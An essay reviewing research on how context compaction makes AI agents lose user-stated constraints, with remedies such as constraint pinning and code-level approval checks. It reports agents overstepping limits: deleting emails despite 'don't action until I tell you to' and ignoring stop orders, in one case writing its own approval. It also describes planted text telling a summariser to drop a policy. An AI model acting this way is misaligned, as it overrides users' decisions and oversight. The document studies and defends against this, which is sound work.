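In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an AI agent go through her email. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began clearing the inbox anyway, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

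The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." The blogger Simon Willison reproduces her explanation.

Compaction fits the events, but it may not fully explain them. Screenshots of the chat show Yue ordering the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it went on issuing commands. Those orders were new, so compaction probably isn't why the agent ignored them. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she said she might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Afterwards she asked the agent whether it remembered that it needed her approval. It answered that it did and that it had violated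 the rule, according to the Hindustan Times's *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. That answer is weak evidence that the rule had survived compaction, because her question had just restated it.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "side constraint", modelled an experiment on this incident. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to review 460 emails and suggest deletions, under the constraint "don't act until I tell you to." Its delete tool had no approval step, so the instruction was the only safeguard against unauthorised deletions. The emails totalled about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the context once it passed 100,000. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on, using one of five phrasings, but never authorised a deletion.

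Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30, and the summary had dropped the constraint in 28 of those. When the scripted user restated the constraint in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions.

The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) whose summaries included the constraint, compared with 28 of the 75 (37%) whose summaries omitted it. These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions come from only 20 summaries, each continued five times.

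The comparison with the restated constraint is the most informative because both versions start from the same summary and mailbox. Restating the constraint prevented more than half of the breaches, so the missing constraint must have caused many of them. The 13 remaining breaches are harder to explain. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool.

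A distorted task description may have contributed. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary changed a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails. Repeating "don't act until I tell you to" doesn't correct that description.

### Selection before the request is known

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how widely used agents such as Codex and Claude Code compact their context:

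1. The agent starts with a system prompt and descriptions of its tools. It then adds every user message, model response and tool result.
2. Before each call to the model, the software checks the length of this history. Compaction typically starts when the history fills a set share of the context window, such as 95%.
3. The software either selects items to keep or asks a model to write a summary.
4. The result replaces the history, and the agent continues from there.
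5. The next compaction works on a history that already contains the earlier summary.

In simplified notation, let $H_t$ be the history at step $t$, $C$ the compactor, $M$ the model and $q$ the next request. The symbol $\oplus$ denotes concatenation.

$$\hat{H}_t = C(H_t) \qquad\qquad \text{answer} = M(\hat{H}_t \oplus q)$$

The request $q$ doesn't appear in the first equation because the compactor has to select what to keep before the user writes the message that makes a constraint matter. It can only select by relevance to the work in progress.

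This makes compaction a second form of selection by relevance, and in some ways a harsher one than top-k retrieval.

| | Top-k retrieval | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| What decides | Similarity to the request | Apparent usefulness for continuing the task |
| When | After the request arrives | Before the request arrives |
| What happens to an omitted constraint | It stays in the store, and another request may retrieve it | It leaves the context, and later summaries have nothing to copy it from |

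Many agents keep the full transcript on disk but stop working from it. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate the cost of summarising the history afresh for every request. With Claude Fable 5, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would cost 13 dollars, and writing it would take about 26 minutes.

A system with a memory store can lose a constraint when it summarizes the conversation or when it searches the store. A later search may still find the constraint if the system saved the user's own message before compaction, but if it saved only the summary, no search can recover a constraint that the summary left out.

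The prompt also steers the summariser towards the task. In its standard compaction prompt, Anthropic asks for a summary that lets the model continue making progress and includes the current state, next steps and lessons learned. In the Lisbon case, a summary written on day 12 would need to include the date of the move, the handover plan and the unanswered questions about clients. The assistant could use all of these to continue the work without knowing that the team mustn't hear about Lisbon.

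### What ConPACT measured

Wang and colleagues followed the inbox experiment with ConPACT, a larger set of tests. They wrote 15 constraints, three for each of their five categories, and inserted each into 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens in each of three settings: chat, tool use and online research. In the default version, the constraint appeared once, at the end of the user's first message. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the constraint was still present. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries checked.

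The compactors retained 17% of the constraints on average. Those that used open-weight models or mechanical rules averaged about 6%, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 50% on longer histories of 220,000 tokens. The table shows the share retained by five of the eight compactors. "Pi" is the summarisation prompt that OpenClaw uses.

| Compactor | Tool use, % | Research, % | Chat, % |
|---|---|---|---|
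| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The Pi prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, which helped in the research and tool-use settings but not in chat. The chat histories are somewhat artificial because each joins about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A summariser might reasonably treat an instruction from the first one as expired, although the default wording included "For the rest of this session." The research histories at 100,000 tokens are unbroken, and the open-weight models lost at least 80% of the constraints there too.

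Lack of space is a poor explanation for the dropped constraints. When the history was 100,000 tokens long, the summaries averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens, which is enough room for one more sentence. They were about as long when the history was only 10,000 tokens, yet retention of the constraint then reached about 90% in the tool-use setting. As the history grows, the summariser has more material to choose from but writes a summary of about the same length.

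A constraint's position strongly affected whether it was retained. In the tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt retained 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues think this is because the instruction to summarise comes at the end, so later constraints are closer to it. Halving the history raised retention by 23 points for constraints at the start but by only 1 point for those at the end, which supports this explanation. A constraint that a user states once at the beginning, as on day 1 in the Lisbon case, is therefore the most likely to be dropped.

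Repeating a constraint improved retention, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off at around thirty. Marking it as important also helped, raising gpt-oss-120b's retention in the tool-use setting from 24.4% to 38.3% with the Pi prompt and no statement of scope. Asking the summariser directly to preserve every lasting constraint worked better in the chat setting, where retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models still lost more than 60% of the constraints.

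Retaining a constraint matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested whether it does with a multiple-choice question for each constraint. For six constraints whose violations are easy to observe, they also let gpt-oss-120b respond freely and call tools. The table shows how often the model obeyed those six in the tool-use setting.

| What the model receives | Multiple choice, % | Free response, % |
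|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 43.3 | 27.8 |
| Full history with the constraint | 66.0 | 73.4 |
| Summary | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| Summary, then the constraint | 97.0 | 99.7 |

With only the summary, the model behaved almost as if the user had never stated the constraint. But it also broke the constraint in more than a quarter of free responses when the full history contained it, so compaction doesn't account for the whole gap between the summary and near-perfect compliance. In the last row, the constraint appears right next to the request, and this placement may also improve compliance.

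### Constraints that users wrote themselves

People rarely attach a rule about metric units to an unrelated conversation, so Wang and colleagues collected 126 constraints from real GitHub issues, where people report software problems, along with records of coding agents working on those issues. No compactor in this test retained more than 28.6% of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated the constraint while they worked.

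Losing these constraints did less harm, however. LLMLingua-2, which shortens text by deleting individual tokens, retained 0.8% of the constraints, yet the model still chose the compliant answer 80.2% of the time. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention was 28.6% and compliance was 83.3%. Adding the constraint after the summary raised compliance to between 92.9% and 97.6%. The model probably would have complied with many of these constraints anyway, or could infer them from the rest of the work. Low retention therefore overstates the practical damage when a constraint agrees with what a competent programmer would do.

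### Governance Decay

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured rule breaches using requests that directly invite them. In one scenario, a company's assistant has a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. The assistant refuses to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer, but sends it after compaction has removed the rule.

Each of the nine tasks states a policy, adds routine work, and ends with a request that breaks the policy if the agent carries it out in the obvious way. Software checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an outside address. Seven models completed 1,323 episodes, 189 in each of seven conditions. Three of the conditions show the effect of ordinary compaction.

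| Model | Breaches with no policy, % | Policy in full context, % | After compaction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Across all compacted contexts from five of the models, including some with hostile text, agents never broke the policy when it survived compaction and broke it 38% of the time when it didn't. A separate check of 81 compaction episodes gave similar results, with no breaches among the 18 policies that survived and a 40% breach rate among the 63 that were lost. Whether a policy survived is partly a matter of judgement. The three judge models in that check agreed with one another only 62% to 83% of the time, and one labelled every policy as lost.

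These comparisons could still mislead if policies tend to disappear in the harder tasks. Chen addressed this by editing summaries for GLM-5.1. The agent broke the policy in 60% of trials when it was removed from the summary, and in none when it was put back into the same summary. The agent also never broke the policy in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations at that scale.

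Compaction raised breaches by 50 percentage points for organisational rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on emails in other languages, but by only 6 points for safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Training already makes models reluctant to break many safety norms, so an agent may refuse even when the summary has dropped the rule. The smaller increase therefore doesn't mean that the summaries preserved safety norms better. Training doesn't provide this protection for a user's wish to keep her move to Lisbon secret.

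The way a policy reached the agent also mattered. In a test with three models and the five organisational rules, breaches rose by 50 points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. They didn't rise when it was in the system message, because the software exempts that message from compaction. The result for memory entries shows that retrieval protects a constraint only temporarily, because the retrieved constraint becomes part of the history that the next compaction may shorten.

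### Who writes the summary

Chen also had three models write summaries for one another. The table gives the breach rate for each combination over 15 trials.

| Summariser | DeepSeek as agent, % | GLM as agent, % | Claude as agent, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM seems reliable when it works from its own summaries, but it broke the policy in more than half of the trials when DeepSeek or Claude had written them. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failures and the agent doesn't, but the agent also matters. With DeepSeek's summaries, the breach rate ranged from 33% when Claude was the agent to 93% when DeepSeek was. A summary that leaves out the policy makes a breach possible, and the agent's caution affects how often one happens.

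GLM's good results also depend on the software around it. When Chen ran it with the summariser from LangMem, a memory library for agents, it broke the policy in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-5.4-mini's results also varied in ConPACT, where it retained 98% of constraints in one setting and 6.7% in another with the same prompt. Some models lose few constraints under particular conditions, but none of these studies identifies one that does so reliably.

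Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and allowing longer ones helped considerably. As the limit rose from 15 to 300 words, the share of policies that survived increased from 23% to 88%, and breaches fell from 28% to 7%, though DeepSeek still broke the policy in 20% of cases at 300 words. However, Chen's histories were only several thousand tokens long. Wang and colleagues' compactors wrote summaries of roughly similar length from 100,000 tokens and lost most constraints, so a limit that is generous for a short session may be too tight for a long one.

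Long sessions also involve repeated compaction. In another of Chen's tests, the breach rate rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. If a later summary is based on an earlier one that omits the constraint, a generous limit can't restore it.

### Facts that outlive their limits

When a user limits how information may be used, the most harmful summary keeps the information and drops the limit. "User is moving to Lisbon in June; team needs a handover plan" describes the user's situation well, but it omits that the move is secret, which leaves the model with no reason to withhold it. If the summary also left out Lisbon, the planning update might be less helpful, but the model couldn't disclose the destination.

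Task-focused summaries seem likely to keep the move and drop the ban, because only the move explains the work. Later summaries may then repeat the move as an ordinary fact about the user, with no sign that she shared it in confidence.

The inbox summary that turned suggestions into deletions shows a related loss, in which a limited permission became a general one. Chen's figures may also show this kind of loss. DeepSeek broke policies more often after compaction (59%) than when nobody had stated a policy (37%), and Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden task look normal while dropping the rule. Each condition had 27 trials, with 16 breaches after compaction and 10 without a stated policy, so the difference could be due to chance. Neither ConPACT nor Chen's benchmark separately counts summaries that keep information but drop the restriction on it, so their frequency is unknown.

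### Why task scores hide the loss

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied compaction in long coding tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lower threshold and twice at the higher. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at low thresholds on one of the three benchmarks and possibly on a second.

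Scores held up because the agents' work was on disk. If a summary omits a function that the agent wrote, the agent can still read it in the file. But a rule about how to do the work often exists only in the conversation, and a benchmark that checks the finished program may not detect that the rule is gone.

In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, agents must recreate an existing program from scratch. They may not copy the original, use the internet, or submit an implementation derived from the original. Although the compaction prompt asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of these three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better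 summaries, but they can't separate this from other differences in training.

The researchers also examined 44 real sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another pass checked whether each was still in the next summary. The summaries kept 81%, far more than in ConPACT. They dropped 6.2% of the specifications of what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work (process constraints) and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could change. With a second judge model, the total loss was 24.5% rather than 19%, but the broad pattern was the same. ConPACT's compactors also retained process constraints less than any other type.

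### From lost constraints to breaches

Salle and colleagues then checked whether agents broke constraints more often after a summary dropped them, and the results were less clear than Chen's. In SWE-chat, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). On ProgramBench, agents broke constraints in 0.6% of cases after a summary dropped them and 0.3% after a summary kept them. Both differences are in the expected direction, but both could easily be due to chance.

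The formula for the overall breach rate, $V = p\,v_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,v_{\text{out}}$, shows how far apart the studies are. In Chen's 81 rechecked episodes, 22% of policies survived, the breach rate was 0% with the policy present and 40% without it, and

$$V = 0.22 \times 0 + 0.78 \times 0.40 \approx 31\%$$

A perfect summariser would have prevented every breach. In SWE-chat, 85% of the constraints that became relevant again had survived, which gives

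$$V = 0.85 \times 0.19 + 0.15 \times 0.29 \approx 20.5\%$$

Preserving every constraint would have lowered this only to about 19%, assuming the agents had followed the restored constraints as well as the others.

Much of the gap probably comes from the requests. Chen's final request always gives the model a reason to break a rule, and the organisational rules forbid things that an assistant would normally do. Such conflicts are less common in ordinary programming, and half of the dropped constraints in SWE-chat never became relevant again. Some breaches are also unrelated to compaction. On two ProgramBench tasks, 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule did so before the first summary.

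The average for programming sessions is therefore a poor guide when later requests will keep giving the assistant chances to break a rule. Every planning update gives the assistant a reason to mention Lisbon, so a user whose day-1 instruction was lost would be in a situation much closer to Chen's than to a typical SWE-chat programmer's.

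## Keeping constraints in the context at all times

Top-k retrieval and compaction both select what the model will see, and either can leave out a constraint that still applies. A developer can exempt constraints from this selection instead of trying to improve it. The software then puts every active constraint into the context at every step, whatever the request is about.

Software engineers call such a rule an invariant, meaning a condition that a program must satisfy at every step. To establish one, a developer shows that the condition is true at the start and that no operation can make it false. A search that finds the right constraint 95% of the time is useful but doesn't establish an invariant, because any search can fail.

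### Three invariants

Let $S_t$ be the set of constraints active at step $t$, meaning those the user has stated and not withdrawn, and whose scope hasn't ended. As before, $M_t$ is the memory store and $a_t$ is the action. $\mathcal{A}_c$ now stands for the actions that are consistent with constraint $c$, and $X_t$ is the context. Three possible invariants, for every $c$ in $S_t$, are

$$\text{Storage: } c \in M_t \qquad\quad \text{Presence: } c \in X_t \qquad\quad \text{Enforcement: } a_t \in \mathcal{A}_c$$

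Storage means the store holds every active constraint in the user's own words. Presence means those words are in the context at each step. Enforcement means the system can't execute an action that breaks an active constraint. Each comes closer than the last to controlling behaviour, but enforcement doesn't require presence, because a program can block an email even if the model never read the rule against sending it.

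| Invariant | Effect in the Lisbon case | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | None on day 20, because the store already held the instruction | The search can still leave the instruction out |
| Presence | The model reads the instruction along with the handover notes | The model can still mention Lisbon |
| Enforcement | No update that reveals the move reaches the team | The software has to recognise every way of revealing it |

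Storing the constraints matters more after compaction, because the software can restore an instruction that the summary dropped. Keeping a constraint in the context at all times sets $p$ to 1 in the formula for the overall breach rate, so the overall rate equals $v_{\text{in}}$, the rate at which the model breaks constraints that are in its context.

All three invariants refer to $S_t$, but none of them includes a method for determining it. If the software doesn't recognise "My team doesn't know yet" as a constraint, it can satisfy all three for every constraint on its list and still reveal the secret.

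### Core memory and instruction files

MemGPT, an early memory system for language models, treats the context as a limited resource. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* compares its design to an operating system that moves data between working memory and disk. Letta, the framework that grew out of MemGPT, has a core memory that is always in the context and an archival memory that the model has to search. Storing an instruction in core memory satisfies the presence invariant. If the instruction is in archival memory, a search can still leave it out in favor of notes that better match the request.

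Letta-Sim's score on TriggerBench suggests that an always-visible block can help, but its contents still have to be chosen. MemGPT moves text according to what the task needs at the moment, so it also selects by relevance. On day 12 of the Lisbon case, a model short of space might reasonably replace the day-1 instruction with a list of client deadlines. A developer could prevent this by reserving part of core memory for constraints and letting only the user edit it.

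Coding agents often use files for the same purpose. *Agent memory*, an overview for developers from the Agentic AI Foundation, describes two common formats. AGENTS.md gives agents a predictable place to find a project's build commands, tests and conventions, and CLAUDE.md holds instructions that people write for Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code also has an "auto memory", where the model writes its own notes about patterns, corrections and preferences.

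AAIF recommends keeping conventions approved by a project's maintainers separate from what an agent inferred while working, because the two have different status. In the Lisbon case, one file might contain both the user's instruction and the model's own rule, "Planning updates explain the reason for each change." The two would conflict in the next planning update. If the file didn't show who wrote each line, the model would have no good reason to prefer the user's.

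Files also accumulate old decisions, duplicates and speculation, so a user who wants to remove an instruction can easily miss a line, as Yue thought she might have. People can read and correct such files, which is an advantage over a vector store, but this takes manual work.

Even a well-kept file guarantees at most that the instructions are in the context, and only if the software loads it into every request and protects it from compaction. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the official documentation of several products. They note that the location of a Claude Code memory file shows its scope, but that its contents are only context for the model unless a developer adds checks on the tools. AAIF gives no measurement of how reliably agents follow such files.

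A file also helps only with instructions that someone puts in it. The Lisbon user gave hers in conversation, as most people would.

### Constraint Pinning

Chen, who measured how compaction erases policies, also tested a remedy called Constraint Pinning. It changes the software around the model and needs no training:

1. The software extracts constraints from the conversation and copies them into a separate buffer.
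2. Compaction summarises the rest of the history and leaves the buffer alone.
3. After each compaction, the software inserts the pinned constraints word for word into the new context.
4. At each step, it checks that the context still implies every pinned constraint.

Compaction had raised the breach rate from 0% to 30% across the seven models, and pinning returned it to 0% in all of them. A larger run with five of the models also had no breaches with pinning (95% confidence interval: 0 to 1.4%). The pinned policy took up about 47 tokens after each compaction, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

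Chen compared pinning with other protections on three models and the five organisational rules. The second column gives the results when material the agent reads contains an attacker's instruction to the summariser to omit the policy.

| Protection | Breaches after ordinary compaction, % | Breaches after compaction with planted text, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 42 |
| A prompt that marks outside content as untrusted | 43 | 45 |
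| Policy in the system message | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint Pinning | 0 | 0 |

Marking content as untrusted doesn't help because it can't restore a rule that the summary has already dropped. Putting a rule in the system message works as well as pinning it, but the operator of a service usually controls that message, so this doesn't help with rules that a user states in conversation or that the system retrieves from memory.

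A simpler method that also worked in the benchmark is to always keep the oldest turn when compacting the history. It led to no breaches, while the other three compaction methods led to breaches in 26% to 38% of cases. But the policy comes at the beginning of every task in the benchmark. Keeping the oldest turn would protect the Lisbon instruction if it opened the session, but not a second instruction that the user gave on day 9.

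Chen tested whether pinning made the agents refuse too much, using seven permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something below the spending limit. Agents completed 99% of 84 attempts with pinning, and 90% when the policy was in the full history but not pinned. Repeating the rule therefore seems to have made its limits clearer, though the difference is only about eight attempts.

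The 0% figure depends on two favourable conditions. The models in this benchmark never broke a visible policy, so $v_{\text{in}}$ was already zero and keeping the policy visible was enough. The figure also covers only constraints already in the buffer, and Chen gives no error rate for extracting them. The method needs a rule that the software can quote, which excludes implied constraints such as "My team doesn't know yet." Pinning alone also doesn't verify whether a later message that lifts a constraint is genuine.

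### Recognising what to pin

Wang and colleagues did measure the extraction step. After each user message, their extractor uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to check whether the message contains a lasting constraint. The model also receives the previous assistant message, so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the list of constraints found so far, so that it doesn't add duplicates. By default it returns nothing, and it discards uncertain cases. When the context is compacted, the software adds the list after the summary.

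The table averages the results over several compactors. The compliance figures come from multiple-choice questions with two options.

| Setting | Retained by the summary, % | Retained by the extractor, % | Compliance with summary alone, % | Compliance with the extractor's list, % | Compliance with the original constraint added, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6 | 93.7 | 54.4 | 96.2 | 98.4 |
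| Research | 5.4 | 95.1 | 53.7 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Chat | 1.1 | 90.3 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 94.4 |

The extractor brings compliance to within about two points of the level achieved with the original constraint, so most of the loss occurred because the summary did not keep the constraint. The extractor also adds little delay, taking at most 13 seconds in total for chat histories of 100,000 tokens, which had 257 user messages on average.

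On average, the extractor retained 97.1% of Preference constraints but only 88.2% of Action constraints, and in chat it missed about one in six Action constraints. Unfortunately, this means it is more likely to miss a rule against sending emails than a preference for metric units.

Discarding uncertain cases keeps the list short but makes the extractor likely to miss constraints that users only imply. The test constraints were easy to recognise because their default wording began "For the rest of this session." The retention figures also don't count temporary instructions that the extractor stores by mistake, which could later cause false alarms.

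The software stores the small model's one-sentence paraphrase of each constraint, along with a short quotation as evidence, so it doesn't quite satisfy the storage invariant. "Don't tell my team about my move to Lisbon until I say so" could become "Keep the user's move confidential", which omits both the audience and the condition that ends the secrecy. Adding the full original sentence to the context would avoid this but use a few more tokens.

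The extractor searches only user messages for constraints, so the model's own notes can't become standing constraints. A note such as "Planning updates explain the reason for each change" would stay off the list because the user never said it. Instructions in a web page or tool result would also stay off the list, unless the user pasted them into a message.

### Duplicate notes and the storage gate

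If the model decides what to save, it may save the same constraint several times. In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) found that these copies can crowd out other constraints. In their experiment, a user planning a trip stated five lasting constraints early in a six-turn conversation and asked for all of them at the end. The model could see only the last four messages, so it needed another way to keep the constraints. Khan and Lipizzi ran each of four GPT-5 family models five times per condition.

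| What the model could use | Constraints recalled out of 5, range of the models' averages |
|---|---|
| The last four messages | 0 |
| The same, with a warning that earlier messages disappear | 0 |
| Tools for saving and retrieving memories | 3.6–4.8 |
| The same tools with a storage gate | 4.8–5.0 |
| An order to restate every constraint in every reply | 5.0 |

With memory tools alone, the models missed 18 of the 100 constraints. The store lost no records, but the search left the missed constraints out of the eight items it returned. The models had saved up to four versions of a single constraint, and such copies took up two to five of the eight places. All 18 misses came from stores with at least 11 items.

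This is the most direct evidence of crowding out by a model's own notes, because Khan and Lipizzi recorded what was in the store and what the search returned. It differs somewhat from the Lisbon case, because the copies were notes about other constraints rather than current work, and the user's last message explicitly asked for the constraints.

The storage gate is a duplicate filter and doesn't check who has the authority to change a memory. Before each save, the software finds the most similar stored item and silently skips the save if the similarity is at least 0.70. Khan and Lipizzi chose this threshold from the logs of the earlier runs, where notes about different constraints never had a similarity above 0.496. The gate blocked 109 duplicates without rejecting a new constraint, and 18 of the 20 runs recalled all five constraints. In one of the other two, the model never tried to save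 one of the constraints. In the other, "Traveler is vegetarian" and "User is vegetarian" were too dissimilar for the gate to treat as duplicates.

Such a gate could cause trouble when the user changes her mind. If she says "You can tell my team about the move now," the gate may skip the message because it is so similar to the day-1 instruction, while the tool still reports that it saved the message. The experiment didn't include changes of mind, but AAIF describes a related problem in a study by Margalit and colleagues of MemClaw, a shared memory service. Its duplicate detection could reject a contradictory entry before the software could replace the old one.

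Restating every constraint in every reply did best, and it needs no memory store because each reply carries the list into the next turn. In a 25-turn version, the models copied the list 24 times without losing a constraint. The cost grows with the length of the conversation and the number of constraints. After 25 turns, it was 23% to 58% higher than with no memory, compared with 0% to 26% higher for the gated tools. Readers can also see the restated constraints, so a planning update that ends with "Don't tell my team about my move to Lisbon" would break that instruction.

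### Position and number

A constraint can have almost no effect even when it is in the context. Wang and colleagues gave three models a history of about 100,000 tokens with a constraint in the first user message, and compared this with giving them a short summary followed by the constraint.

| Model | Compliance without the constraint, % | Constraint at the start of the full history, % | Constraint after the summary, % |
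|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 99.4 |

The conditions in the last two columns both satisfy the presence invariant, but for Qwen and Gemma the constraint raised compliance by less than 2 points in one and by more than 50 in the other. The two conditions differ in context length as well as in the constraint's position, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Pinning should put constraints close to the current request, but even so, some breaches will remain. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the scripted user restated the constraint.

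A longer list of constraints makes the model more likely to break at least one. If a model obeys each applicable constraint 99% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of obeying all $n$ of them is $0.99^n$, which is 86% for 15 constraints and 61% for 50. Compliance with each constraint may also fall as the list grows, because the model has to divide its attention among more rules.

The evidence on this second problem is mixed. Chen pinned the relevant policy among 15 others and recorded no breaches in 60 trials. However, the true breach rate could still be up to about 5%, and only one of the rules applied to the request. Chen also cites *Constraint Decay*, a 2026 study by Dente, Satriani and Papotti, in which coding agents increasingly violated structural constraints as requirements accumulated. Many requirements can apply at once in a programming task, whereas most entries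 on a personal assistant's list are irrelevant to a given request. This may explain why the results differ, but neither result establishes a general limit on how many constraints a model can follow.

Space is a smaller concern at first. At 47 tokens each, 16 constraints take about 750 tokens and 200 take 9,400. But if the list grows too long to include in full, the software has to choose which constraints to include, and choosing by similarity would bring back the crowding-out problem. A developer can shorten the list more safely by attaching constraints to specific tools or recipients. The Lisbon instruction could then appear whenever the assistant writes to the team, whatever the subject.

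### Checks in program code

Pinning depends on the model to obey what it reads. For some constraints, a developer can avoid this dependence by putting a check in ordinary program code between the model and its tools. A model can't delete an email by itself. It produces a request to run a delete tool, and other software carries it out. With a confirmation check, the process would be:

1. The model requests the deletion of particular emails.
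2. The code sees that deletion needs approval and holds the request.
3. The user sees the list of emails and approves or rejects it with a button outside the conversation.
4. The code deletes only the emails on the approved list.

A confirmation button that the model can't press would have stopped both of the odd breaches in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues. An approval written by the agent wouldn't count, and a delete call sent along with a request for confirmation would wait until the user answered.

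Such a check suits "do not delete" because the code only has to recognise a tool's name. Code can also enforce slightly more complex rules. Chen's benchmark uses code to detect breaches such as a purchase above 100 dollars, and that code could have blocked the same calls before they ran.

The code has nothing as definite to check for when the instruction is "Be discreet". Ding and colleagues describe a rubric by Koch (2026) that reserves automatic checks at the moment of action for controls that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive. Discretion is rarely determinate, since it depends on what the readers already know and could infer. The Lisbon instruction is between these two extremes, and a developer could try to enforce it in several ways.

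| Check before an email reaches the team | What it would catch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block any message containing "Lisbon" | The day-20 update | Misses "our manager is moving to Portugal" and blocks harmless news about a client in Lisbon |
| Ask a second model whether the message reveals the move | Many indirect mentions | The second model can also be wrong |
| Hold every message until the user approves it | Anything the user notices | The user has to read every message |

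Only the last check gives a definite guarantee, that no email goes out without approval. It turns a vague constraint into an exact one and leaves the judgement to the person who knows the secret. But someone who must approve dozens of emails a week may stop reading them carefully, so the check is best kept for messages to people who mustn't know the secret.

Khan and Lipizzi tested a different check that searches memory before each action. Their agent handled 24 security alerts, 12 of which repeated earlier ones. Program code searched the memory store to see whether the agent had already investigated each incident. With a fast store, the agent repeated none of the 12 investigations. When each search took an extra 110 milliseconds, more than the 100 milliseconds allowed per turn, it repeated 7.2 on average.

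The stored answers were correct at both speeds. The repeats happened because the software skipped any check that didn't fit within the time limit and let the action go ahead. This is acceptable when a missed check only wastes effort. For deletions, the code has to block the action if it can't complete the check, or it doesn't enforce the constraint.

A check also covers only the routes a developer has thought of. An agent that can't use the delete tool might still delete files through a command line. If the agent can edit the settings that list which actions need approval, it can remove the protection. Those settings therefore need the same editing restrictions as the pinned text.

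### Rules for changing the memory

The three invariants above describe what should be true at one step. Ding and colleagues propose five more that limit how a system may change and use its memory over time. They label every stored item with details including who authorised its use, whom and what it is for, where it came from, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. The Lisbon instruction could then be stored as a policy, an option missing from the extraction prompt used by Yuan and colleagues.

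| Invariant | Requirement | Application to the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An item may influence an action only under a current permission, which can't silently widen again once it has narrowed | A past update that mentioned Lisbon doesn't permit the next one to do so |
| Scope non-expansion | No operation may silently widen the people or purposes an item is for | A note for the user's own planning stays out of messages to the team |
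| Deletion propagation | Deleting an item also removes it from summaries, embeddings and other copies | Deleting the move also removes it from the handover notes |
| Provenance preservation | A condensed note keeps enough information about its sources for someone to verify and revise it | The handover note leads back to what the user said |
| Rollback traceability | Every action has a link to the items that justified it | After a disclosure, the user can find other updates based on the same note |

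Scope non-expansion could have prevented the disclosure even if the search had missed the instruction, because the software would have withheld the note that mentions Lisbon. The model would have had to label the note as unsuitable for the team when writing it on day 9. That may be easier than finding the instruction on day 20, since both the note and the instruction concern the move. Rollback traceability would help only after the disclosure, and couldn't undo it.

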